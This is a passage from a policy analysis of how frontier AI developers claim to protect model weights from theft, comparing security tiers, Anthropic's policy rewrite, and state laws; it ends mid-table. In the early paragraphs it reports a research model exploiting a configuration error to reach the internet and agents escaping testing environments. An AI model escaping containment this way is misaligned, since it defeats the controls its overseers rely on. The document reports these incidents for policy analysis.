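Some of the repairs should make weight theft harder too. OpenAI redesigned its research environment so that an attacker who compromises one workload cannot automatically reach the internet or other internal networks. This also makes it harder to send stolen weights out. It reduced standing privileges, the permissions that people or programs hold all the time, which makes a hijacked account less useful.

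Other safeguards, such as OpenAI's new monitors, have little to do with theft. The monitors check a model's internal activity, reasoning and actions for dangerous behavior, and would not necessarily notice an engineer copying files from storage.

OpenAI's November 18 statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, is also organized around what models do. Its headings cover containing models during research, monitoring them when employees use them, and preventing misuse and misalignment after release, but none covers stolen weights. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI trains models without live internet access, has teams of models test the barriers by trying to escape, and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt the job.

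The statement includes one disclosure that may bear on theft. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access. An error like this might also let an intruder send data out. How much it weakened the protection of model weights depends on what else the model could reach from that environment and how much data could have left. Catching the model and stopping work to fix the gap is better evidence that a control works than listing the control is.

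California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped from testing environments, EconoTimes reported the same day. The state wants a court to order safeguards. The case does not directly test OpenAI's claims about the High standard, because none of the incidents at issue are thefts of model weights.

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders examine other parts of its safety work. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes a secure workspace on OpenAI's premises and rules for publishing results. OpenAI could use a similar arrangement to let security specialists try to steal the weights and report whether they succeeded. That would largely answer Stein-Perlman's criticism without revealing how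 the defenses work.

The day after that announcement, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). It rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, High in biology and chemistry, and Critical in cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under the April 2025 framework, the self-improvement rating adds no new security requirement, because the biology rating already calls for the High standard. But the self-improvement capability makes theft more harmful, because a rival could use the stolen model to speed up its own research, as Greenblatt had warned about ASL-3.

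## What did Google DeepMind and xAI claim, and which claims were believed?

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and xAI each made a short claim about the security of their models and published nothing to support it. DeepMind claimed to meet RAND's SL2, the level meant to stop opportunistic attempts by professional hackers. xAI claimed it could stop any "motivated non-state actor". Stein-Perlman believed DeepMind's claim but not xAI's, though he thought SL2 was too low for the model DeepMind was protecting.

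### A security level for each capability

For each of its capability thresholds, the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), DeepMind recommends a RAND security level and briefly explains why. It describes the recommended level as the minimum for the whole industry and adds that its own security may often be better. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the version in force that August, borrows only RAND's principles, not the concrete measures RAND lists for each level. Outsiders can therefore learn from a claim to meet SL2 which attackers DeepMind aims to stop, but not which controls it uses.

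DeepMind has since revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* twice, in September 2025 and April 2026. The table shows the main recommendations in each version.

| What the model can do | February 2025 | September 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Help people carry out high-impact cyberattacks | SL2 | SL2 | SL2+ |
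| Manipulate people well enough to cause severe harm | No threshold | SL2 | SL2+ |
| Substantially speed up AI progress | SL3 | SL3 | SL3 |
| Fully automate AI research | SL4 | SL4 | SL4 |

DeepMind weighs the harm a theft could do against the slower research that comes with stronger security. For cyberattacks, it chose SL2 partly because defenders may also benefit from AI, so the net harm from a theft is unclear. In the February 2025 table, it recommends stronger security for a model that doubles the pace of AI progress than for one that substantially helps someone with few resources cause mass casualties, because a thief could use the first model to build still more powerful ones.

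DeepMind accepted that a leak of the second kind of model "could be highly damaging". It chose SL2 because it thought people with few resources were unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

### What DeepMind said about Deep Think

DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each CCL so that its tests give a warning before a model reaches the CCL. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published on August 1, eight internal and seven external experts tested how much the model could help with each stage of an attack. They estimated that it helped substantially more than web searches with some stages. DeepMind needed further study to decide whether the model had reached the CCL, and released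 it with extra precautions because it could not rule this out.

Nearly all the precautions on the card concern misuse. DeepMind blocked dangerous answers, monitored how people used the model, disabled abusive accounts and tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. On theft, it wrote only that its security measures "have already been aligned with RAND SL2". It called this level "required" by its framework, but the framework only recommends it. DeepMind did not list any security controls or mention an audit.

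The word "already" shows that DeepMind did not move up a tier in response to the alert. It was claiming that its existing security was good enough, whereas Anthropic had announced new controls for its new tier. Before the launch, an internal council also reviewed DeepMind's safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk was acceptable. But DeepMind based that argument on the misuse safeguards and tests of them, and did not publish it.

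### Was SL2 enough?

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Stein-Perlman called the SL2 claim "totally credible" even though DeepMind had not justified it. He didn't explain his judgment, but SL2 is a modest target for a company of Google's size, which has long had to protect valuable data from professional hackers. The claim is easy to believe as a description of DeepMind's usual security, though DeepMind could still have left a copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine.

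He complained that SL2 seemed inadequate to prevent misuse of the models available at the time. DeepMind's framework called for only SL2 at this threshold, so the company appears to have met its own standard. The disagreement is about whether it chose the right one.

DeepMind's reason for choosing SL2 holds only if the person who steals the model also wants a weapon. A criminal gang with no interest in weapons might steal the weights to demand a ransom, then publish them if the company refused to pay. Extremists who could never have broken into Google could then download the model. Stein-Perlman wanted SL3 for this reason.

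Suppose, using invented numbers, that extremists have a 0.1% chance per year of stealing a model themselves, that a criminal gang has a 2% chance, and that half of the gang's thefts end with the weights becoming public. Extremists then have a 1% chance per year of getting the model through the gang, ten times their chance of stealing it themselves. DeepMind's argument leaves out this indirect route. To justify SL2, the company would also have to show that skilled criminals rarely steal the weights or rarely let them get out.

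DeepMind could defend the second point. A gang that publishes a model can no longer sell it as a secret, and a rival AI company that bought it would want to keep it private. But a ransom demand depends on the threat to publish, and a gang that never carries out its threats will find it harder to collect ransoms.

The first point is harder to defend at SL2, because RAND assigned cybercrime syndicates to SL3. A syndicate can work on a single target for months, buy stolen passwords or bribe an employee, and SL2 doesn't cover insiders. DeepMind's September 2025 framework seems to have a similar gap. Its examples of SL2 measures include secure storage, authentication and physical security, but measures to "prevent unilateral access" and to stop data from leaving appear only at SL3. At SL2, a syndicate that took over one well-placed account might therefore not need a second person's approval.

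Google may well have had those extra controls even though DeepMind had not promised them, but outsiders had no way to know. Stein-Perlman pointed out that even Google did not claim to be secure against every motivated non-state thief.

### From SL2 to SL2+

In September 2025, DeepMind widened the weapons threshold from help for low-resourced actors to help for "low to medium resourced actors". This weakened its case for SL2, because actors with more money can hire better thieves. DeepMind kept SL2, arguing that these actors were still unlikely to be as capable as the groups in OC3, RAND's class for attackers such as cybercrime syndicates. That argument again leaves out syndicates that steal a model for their own reasons.

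DeepMind also changed how it judges whether a model has crossed a threshold. It began estimating how much additional harm a model would cause in particular scenarios, whereas before it had focused mainly on what the model could do. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL and had not even set off the weapons alert. The report added that later analysis had shown that Deep Think was also below the CCL.

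Gemini 3 Pro had nevertheless done better than Deep Think on a set of questions about cloning DNA, and about as well on a difficult virology test. DeepMind had a reasonable explanation for the lower rating, which was that outside testers of the model's chemical and biological abilities found it might save trained users time but gave less skilled users little help, and sometimes hindered them more than it helped. Still, readers cannot tell how much of the lower rating came from better evidence and how much from the new definition.

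Since Gemini 3 Pro had reached no CCL, the framework did not require a particular security level, and DeepMind did not name one. It listed seven kinds of measures against theft and unauthorized access, including physical security, threat detection and rewards for people who report flaws. This is more detail than it gave for Deep Think, but it is less useful for judging the company's security, because DeepMind did not say which thieves the measures should stop. Google seems unlikely to have lowered its security in three months, so SL2 is still a fair guess at the minimum.

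In April 2026, DeepMind raised its recommended security level for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation to "Security Level 2+", a level it defined itself. This level builds on SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks on staff with sensitive access, a round-the-clock response to intrusions, and test attacks that imitate well-funded hackers.

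A staff member at GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed the new version in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The reviewer considered the higher level especially valuable because people increasingly see insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. The reviewer also criticized DeepMind for relying on its own judgment. The company wrote that it might involve outside experts "as needed", but did not specify when, in what role or with what information.

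The new level largely answers Stein-Perlman's criticism, because insiders and well-resourced criminals are the attackers that distinguish SL3 from SL2. But DeepMind still ranks SL2+ below SL3, for which it again lists additional measures to prevent unilateral access and data exfiltration. Anthropic's two-party control and egress limits are measures of this kind. DeepMind also kept its old argument that the people a model would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves. It therefore raised the level without explaining why the lower one had been inadequate.

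Google DeepMind's reporting on later models has concentrated on other safeguards. The mitigations chapter of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has headings for training, safeguards on the model's answers, monitoring after launch, control of the AI itself, and access for trusted users, but no separate heading for the theft of weights.

### xAI's claim

xAI made its claim in the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) published on August 20. The company wrote that it had put "appropriate information security standards" in place, and that these were enough to keep a motivated non-state actor from stealing its "critical model information".

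Taken literally, xAI's claim goes further than Anthropic's. Non-state actors include criminal syndicates, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but also the ten or so elite groups that Anthropic excluded and any xAI engineer who has access to the weights and wants to sell them. xAI also wrote that it could "prevent" theft, whereas Anthropic's standard requires a high degree of protection and RAND describes which attacks a level is likely to stop. xAI may have had a narrower group of thieves in mind, but it did not specify any exceptions. It is also unclear whether "critical model information" means only the weights or also the know-how behind them.

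It is also unclear when xAI implemented this security. The company wrote in August that it had done so, but it had released Grok 4 in July. If xAI finished the work only in August, the model had weaker protection for its first weeks on the market.

Stein-Perlman called the claim "very implausible". He argued that few technology companies are that secure, that xAI had not demonstrated anything about its security, and that there was little reason to expect it to do better than its competitors. He also noted a report, from the day of the announcement, that xAI had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of users' conversations with Grok. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls the claim "not credible" and criticizes xAI for not justifying it or mentioning plans for future security. The two posts overlap so much that they are best counted as one opinion.

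The comparison with other companies is the most persuasive of these arguments. If Google, with far more experience, claimed only SL2, xAI needed to explain how it had done better. The leaked conversations are weaker evidence, because a company can be careless with a chat product and still guard the servers that hold its weights. These arguments don't prove that xAI's claim was false, since a young company can build strict controls from the start, without the constraints of older systems. But readers had no particular reason to think xAI had done this.

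METR counts both xAI and Google DeepMind among the eleven companies whose safety policies include measures to protect model weights. Its comparison records only whether a policy contains such measures, so it does not show whether they work.

xAI has since revised its framework. In the version dated December 31, 2025, xAI (2025) describes layers of safeguards that stop its models from helping with the most difficult steps of an attack. It identifies those steps with help from governments, testing firms, academics and others. In the version of June 30, 2026, xAI (2026) describes a more systematic method, in which it works out scenarios for the most significant risks and lists the causes, possible harms and countermeasures for each.

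Safeguards on a model's answers do not protect its weights. It would be more useful for xAI to apply the scenario method by publishing a scenario in which a criminal gang tries to steal Grok's weights, showing where each line of attack should fail. That would give outsiders something to examine, which they did not have in August 2025.

### Believable claims and sufficient tiers

The table compares what the four companies claimed in the summer of 2025. The verdicts are Stein-Perlman's, except for the last entry in xAI's row. That entry is based on his view that SL3 was appropriate, applied to a claim by xAI that he did not believe.

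| Developer | Attackers named | Evidence offered | Is the claim believable? | Would it be enough if true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and others, but not insiders with access | A list of controls, general certificates, and a design review by unnamed auditors | Doubtful, because of the insiders it excludes | Yes |
| OpenAI | "external and internal adversaries", with no further detail | A general list of practices | Too vague to judge; he guessed slightly above SL2 | Unclear, but his guess falls short of SL3 |
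| Google DeepMind | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts, by reference to SL2 | None | Yes, "totally credible" | No |
| xAI | Any "motivated non-state actor" | None | No, "very implausible" | Probably |

Google DeepMind's security probably matched its description, but the tier it claimed probably would not stop the thieves who pose a serious risk. xAI claimed a level of security that probably would stop them, but gave nobody a reason to believe it had reached that level.

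DeepMind and xAI offered equally little evidence, so Stein-Perlman must have received their claims differently because of what he already believed. In another invented example, an observer starts out 95% confident that Google meets SL2 and 10% confident that a newer company meets SL3. If companies would announce success whether or not they had achieved it, an announcement should not change either figure. But suppose an outside test is passed by 90% of companies that meet a level and 20% of those that don't. One pass would raise confidence in the newer company's claim from 10% to 33%, and a second, independent pass would raise it to 69%. For Google, one pass would raise confidence from 95% to only about 99%. A company that claims an ambitious tier therefore needs to publish much more evidence than one that claims a modest tier.

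This gives companies an awkward incentive to claim a low security tier, because such claims are the easiest to believe. Even so, DeepMind's modest claim was more useful to outsiders than xAI's bold one. A government official who read DeepMind's claim could infer that a determined criminal syndicate might be able to steal Deep Think, and could plan for that. An official who trusted xAI would have concluded, perhaps wrongly, that only states could steal Grok.

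All these verdicts rely heavily on one researcher, Stein-Perlman, who worked from public documents and did not inspect anyone's systems. A security auditor could determine whether Google meets SL2 by examining its computers and staff, but judging whether SL2 is enough takes different expertise, because the answer depends on who would want the weights, how often stolen copies spread, and how much harm people could do with them. Someone who thinks criminals would almost never pass a model on to extremists could accept everything Stein-Perlman wrote about DeepMind's security and still find SL2 adequate for Deep Think.

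## What did the claims commit the companies to, and what remains of those commitments?

When Anthropic announced in May 2025 that ASL-3 was in force, it described its current security and also took on future duties. Its policy required it to keep meeting the standard, and to stop training equally or more capable models if it could not. Anthropic had made the strictest commitments of the three companies, because Google DeepMind only recommended security levels and OpenAI required controls without a clear test of whether they worked. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped most of the duties it had taken on.

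### The duties under version 2.2

RSP version 2.2 required the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to review and re-approve the ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. The first re-approval was due by May 2026, but the version that took effect that February no longer contained this requirement.

If the safeguards fell short, Anthropic could use interim measures, choosing those that changed customers' experience least. As a last resort, it would delete the weights or, if the problem was misuse, withdraw the model. Meanwhile, staff would track the abilities of any new model during training, and pause training once those abilities matched those of the model that needed protection.

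Anthropic could resume training once it met the Security Standard, even if it still failed the Deployment Standard. That makes sense, because a model in training has no customers who could misuse it, but a thief could already steal its weights. It also meant that Anthropic could build its next model only if it judged the current one well protected from theft. The company therefore had equally strong reasons to invest in security and to judge its security good enough.

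### Ways out

Anthropic has always been able to amend the policy, and nobody outside the company's governance has a say in the changes. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new version before it took effect. Since February 2026, Anthropic may publish a new version on the day it takes effect, so outsiders are no longer guaranteed time to object beforehand.

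The policy also had a clause about reckless rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post by Williams and Freund on GovAI's blog, traces its history. In 2023, Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The second version required only that a rival be about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contain similar clauses.

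| Company | When it may do less | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so poses a serious risk to the world | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for US regulation |
| OpenAI | OpenAI confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Do not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
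| Google DeepMind | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None specified |

OpenAI's conditions are the strictest, because it must stay safer than the rival it is reacting to. DeepMind's clause is the loosest, but its security levels were only recommendations.

All three clauses rest on the idea that one company's security achieves little if thieves can get a similar model elsewhere. Whether this is true depends on how thieves behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful company has a 2% chance per year of losing its weights and a careless rival has a 20% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is 21.6%. Halving the careful company's risk lowers that to 20.8%, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. If the rival were just as careful, the same improvement would lower the combined risk from about 4% to 3%, so the careful company's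 work helps almost as much when its rival is careless. But if thieves pick the easiest target, the extra security may achieve nothing.

Criminals who want any dangerous model might well pick the easiest target. A state or an AI company that wants to speed up its own research would prefer the best model, so the clauses are a weaker excuse for the leading developer in the cases where theft would matter most.

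Williams and Freund conclude that the clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. That is correct, but the conditions had some value because Anthropic could use the clause only if it stated publicly that it was weakening its safeguards because of a rival. That statement would have embarrassed the company and informed outsiders.

### The tier that Anthropic never defined

The dispute with Obsolete over ASL-4, reported on the day Opus 4 came out, concerned Anthropic's 2023 promise to define each tier before it trained models that required the one below. A company that defines a tier only once it needs it will be tempted to require no more than it already has, and the promise was meant to prevent this.

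Anthropic's spokesperson said the promise no longer applied because of the October 2024 revision. In the changelog to version 2.2, however, Anthropic lists the decision to drop it under March 31, 2025, less than eight weeks before the ASL-3 announcement. The two accounts are compatible, since the October revision had already changed the meaning of "ASL", which until then had applied to models as well as to sets of safeguards.

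Anthropic argued that dangerous capabilities "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", so keeping the promise would have added needless complexity. It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, and would specify the protections for each new threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Anthropic's point about levels is fair, because a model might become very good at AI research without getting any better at designing weapons, and there is no reason to wait for both before raising security. But Anthropic could have dropped the matched levels and still set out in advance what security against states would involve.

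In version 2.2, Anthropic described the ASL-4 Security Standard only as protection against theft by "state-level adversaries" and planned to add details later. It never published them. Version 3.0 dropped the tier.

### The rewrite of February 2026

For each dangerous capability, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do.

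The first pair covers helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, the capability behind the ASL-3 announcement. Anthropic commits to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections, and Williams and Freund stress that it did not lower any existing protection. Anthropic asks less of the industry than of itself, recommending precautions against "opportunistic theft" of weights, which sounds more like its old ASL-2 standard than ASL-3.

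However, the commitment to ASL-3 became harder to check. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to be highly protected against a list of attackers and gave four criteria for showing that it was. Version 3.0 omits both the list and the criteria, and describes the security half of ASL-3 as "a number of noteworthy security controls". Anthropic writes in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals, that it hopes and expects to remain highly protected against most attackers but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness" against future ones. If a criminal gang stole the weights, Anthropic could now argue, as OpenAI could, that it had maintained the controls it promised.

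Anthropic still names attackers in its Risk Reports, the safety assessments it now publishes every three to six months. It promises to keep its practices in line with these reports or disclose noteworthy changes. It can therefore change the scope of ASL-3 without amending the policy, provided it tells readers afterward.

The change is clearer for more dangerous capabilities. Version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security for a model that dramatically accelerates AI progress, while version 3.0 only recommends RAND SL4 for the whole industry. That recommendation also includes limiting the harm that malicious employees, including the chief executive, could do with the most privileged access. This may explain why Mowshowitz read the rewrite as bringing insiders back into scope, although they are covered only in the part that Anthropic does not commit to.

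The recommendation includes an exception relevant to the dispute over cloud companies. Anthropic writes that the major developers would not need to treat one another as threats to their weights if a credible safety regime bound them all. Google could then host Claude without Anthropic having to guard against Google. No such regime exists, so the exception does not currently apply.

Anthropic adopted two new conditional promises to delay, which apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating research. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If it has strong evidence that all its rivals with such models can make such an argument, it will match their safety or delay until it can. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic used to start with strong future protections,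 which it could lower if rivals were careless, and now starts with weaker ones, which it raises if rivals are careful or far behind.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Security for a model that helps make known biological weapons | High protection against listed attackers | Measures at least as robust as the existing ASL-3 protections |
| Security for a model that dramatically speeds up AI research | At least ASL-4, against theft by states | RAND SL4 as an industry recommendation, with security research and monitoring as Anthropic's own plan |
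| If security falls short | Interim measures, then deletion of the weights and a pause in training | No fixed consequence, but a duty to report noteworthy changes |
| Renewal | Executives re-approve ASL-3 safeguards every year | A Risk Report every three to six months, which executives approve |
| If rivals are careless | Anthropic may lower its protections | The two promises to delay do not apply, unless Anthropic is clearly ahead |

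Four smaller revisions followed. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause even when the policy did not require it. In version 3.2, also from April, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. In version 3.3, from May, it redefined the threshold for novel weapons as a model that can substitute for the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

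Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest version, reduced the number of employees entitled to see the complete Risk Reports. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Now Anthropic must share them with at least 200 employees, while the rest get a lightly redacted version. The company was growing and wanted to keep some highly sensitive information within a smaller group. This is sensible security, since any reader could leak the reports. But it leaves fewer employees able to notice that a public report omits something important, and outsiders depend on such employees because they cannot inspect the company themselves.

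### The case for and against the rewrite

Anthropic's main argument was that the risk from AI depends on every developer. If it paused development to build better protections while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the industry's pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

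The old rules also gave companies a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could mean stopping work or spending enormous sums. Williams and Freund list this among Anthropic's justifications. It is a frank one, because it implies that readers should have been wary of the company's earlier findings that models were still below a threshold.

Karnofsky, who led the work on the rewrite, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected complaints that Anthropic was abandoning hard commitments, and replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always said it might do so if rivals did not follow. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the policy more binding than it was. According to Williams and Freund, he also emphasized how much effort ASL-3 had taken and claimed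 that no one can currently achieve the highest level on RAND's scale.

That last point is a good reason not to promise SL5, but a weaker reason to withdraw a promise of security against states, because RAND's SL4 already aims to stop most of what leading state groups ordinarily attempt. Anthropic argued only that it could not commit to SL4 unilaterally, not that SL4 is impossible.

Mowshowitz objected that the new policy leaves "almost no meaningful commitments" about releasing models, even if Anthropic does everything it describes. The company promises to make a good argument for safety but judges that argument itself. He accepted that nobody can list every red line in advance but thought it a bad sign if a company cannot name any. He saw some value in the Risk Reports, the roadmap, and the requirement that senior figures approve major steps.

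Three months before the rewrite, Habryka had complained that Anthropic was promising more protection from cloud companies than it could deliver. The rewrite makes Anthropic less likely to break such a promise, mostly by promising less. It does not include the clarification he had asked for, an explicit exemption for the large cloud companies. It also gives readers less text than before for judging whether Anthropic claims to be protected from, for example, a Google executive.

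Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later viewed it more favorably. They saw three options. Anthropic could leave its promise to pause in place and honor it, falling behind its rivals. It could leave the promise in place but use the clause about rivals to avoid pausing, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer more transparency instead. They preferred the last option, in part because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

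They still had serious concerns. They thought a pause would have shown governments that a leading company considered the danger real, and that admitting high risk in a report while carrying on will not have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic had let people believe the old promise was firmer than it was. They wanted more commitments that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for the roadmap's goals. The old ASL-3 standard had at least set an expected share of employees working on security, but the new policy does not.

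They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. Two months later, however, Google DeepMind strengthened at least the weight-security part of its framework by moving up to SL2+.

Anthropic's own account is perhaps the best argument against the rewrite. The company says the old policy acted as a "forcing function" that got different departments to work together on ASL-3. But when it built those protections, a rule would have stopped it from training stronger models without them. It now expects public goals with no such penalty to have the same effect.

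### What the roadmap has delivered

Anthropic describes the goals in its roadmap as "not hard commitments". Parts of the roadmap are secret, though all full-time employees can read the complete version. Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal merely because the company cannot achieve it. By October 2026, the roadmap had enough entries to show how these promises work in practice.

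One of Anthropic's early goals was to start "moonshot" projects in security. Its *Previous goals*, an archive of old versions, lists several candidates from February 2026, including a study of whether Anthropic could use confidential computing at every stage of a model's life. That study would have directly addressed Habryka's worry about cloud companies, but Anthropic instead chose a mock research environment under extreme security and a method for proving which model produced a given output.

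For the mock environment, Anthropic planned to simulate isolated networks and matching physical security on a very small scale and see how much they slowed research. It aimed to finish a list of the necessary components, with cost and time estimates, by May 15. On May 5, it moved the deadline to September 30 so that the same people could work on more immediate improvements. It also wrote that, after early discussions, it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

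In October, Anthropic reported that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of this goal. It had built prototype environments, completed the inventory, and begun using the controls listed in it. It had not focused on the physical security controls. It planned to run some models for users in isolated environments "in the near future", which suggests it had become more optimistic about isolation since May.

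The other project produced a working prototype that checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. While building it, Anthropic began attaching cryptographic signatures to all internal traffic to and from its models, and the signatures have already exposed one rare, harmless error. The method would help detect an attacker who secretly replaced or altered a model, but it would not stop anyone from copying the weights.

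Two of the goals that remained on October 19 matter most for theft.

| Goal | Target date | What it would add |
|---|---|---|
| "Leveling up across the board" | July 1, 2027 | A strong majority of a list of key security improvements across the company |
| "Eyes on everything" | January 1, 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for threats and for suspicious behavior by employees or models |

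In October, Anthropic added physical security at data centers to the first goal because it was building more of its own. If it moves the weights into them, it will depend less on cloud companies' staff but will have to guard the buildings itself. Under the second goal, Anthropic would monitor employees with access more closely, including those whom the ASL-3 standard excludes.

The public log improves on the old policy in one respect. Readers can see that Anthropic moved a deadline by four and a half months and why, whereas in May 2025 they learned nothing about how close the company had come to missing its standard. But Anthropic also decides what counts as success, a kind of self-assessment that Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework". It gave itself credit for the mock environment despite setting aside one of the three things it had planned to simulate.

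### The November 2026 delay

The difference between the old policy and the new one soon mattered in practice. In its roadmap, Anthropic had called it plausible that its systems could automate or dramatically speed up AI research "as soon as early 2027". On November 10, 2026, it announced its finding that this threshold had been met, in an amendment to its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the finding rests on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, the company had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already found it plausible that the models of mid-July were past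 it.

The threshold concerns the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, automation is a plausible cause, and the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration. In Anthropic's example, if extra computing power and better methods normally produce a 9-fold gain in a year, double the rate means an 81-fold gain in a year. Version 2.2, which also counted projected progress, would have required at least ASL-4 security at roughly this threshold. Under that version, Anthropic would probably have needed protection against theft by states before it trained or released its next model.

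Under the new rules, Anthropic may go ahead, since neither of its promises to delay seems to apply. The first applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival is close, which it can hardly have, because OpenAI gave a model its own High rating for AI self-improvement that same month. The second applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that all such rivals are safe. It can't have that when they publish so little about their security, so a rival's secrecy can release Anthropic from its duty to wait.

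Anthropic nevertheless announced on November 30 that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), made the announcement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that smaller-scale research continued. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable but thinks companies must slow down enough to proceed safely.

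The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes hold back without a rule forcing it to. The company lost time when competition was intense, and it gave security as one reason. But the delay is a much weaker safeguard than the old rule. Under version 2.2, a pause would have lasted until the company met a security standard. Amodei announced a delay of weeks, while the roadmap's target date for its main security goal is almost six months after January. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

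Amodei also proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The five do not include strong security for model weights, although Anthropic recommends SL4 for the whole industry and argues that it cannot reasonably adopt that level alone.

### What the law adds

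Williams and Freund point out that safety frameworks like Anthropic's have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. The American laws mostly hold companies to their own documents, while the European rules go somewhat further.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorized transfer by people inside or outside the company. The law does not specify how strong the protection must be, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days.

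The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A claim made without evidence, like xAI's from August 2025, might now need some basis. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but the theft of model weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, so stealing a model and leaving it unused would not trigger that duty.

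Anthropic does not automatically break this law if it breaks the RSP. It calls the RSP voluntary and handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework, much as OpenAI does. To prove a violation of the law, a critic who finds that Anthropic broke the RSP would still have to show that the company violated the compliance framework or made a misleading statement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like California's law, the act leaves the level of security to the company.

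Illinois Senate Bill 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Anthropic's RSP already calls for an outside review about once a year, but only of whether the company followed its procedures. How much the Illinois audits help weight security will depend on whether auditors test the controls or only confirm that the company has the documents it promised. Auditors who check a company against its own framework will also have little to check if that framework is vague, as OpenAI's High security standard is.

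The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, comes closest to setting a security level, though the code does not require a particular RAND level. Companies that sign the chapter must define a security goal that specifies which attackers their protections should stop, including insiders and outside attackers not working for a state. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable models, and the code is the easiest way to show compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI signed this chapter.

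| Rule | Does it set a security level? | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
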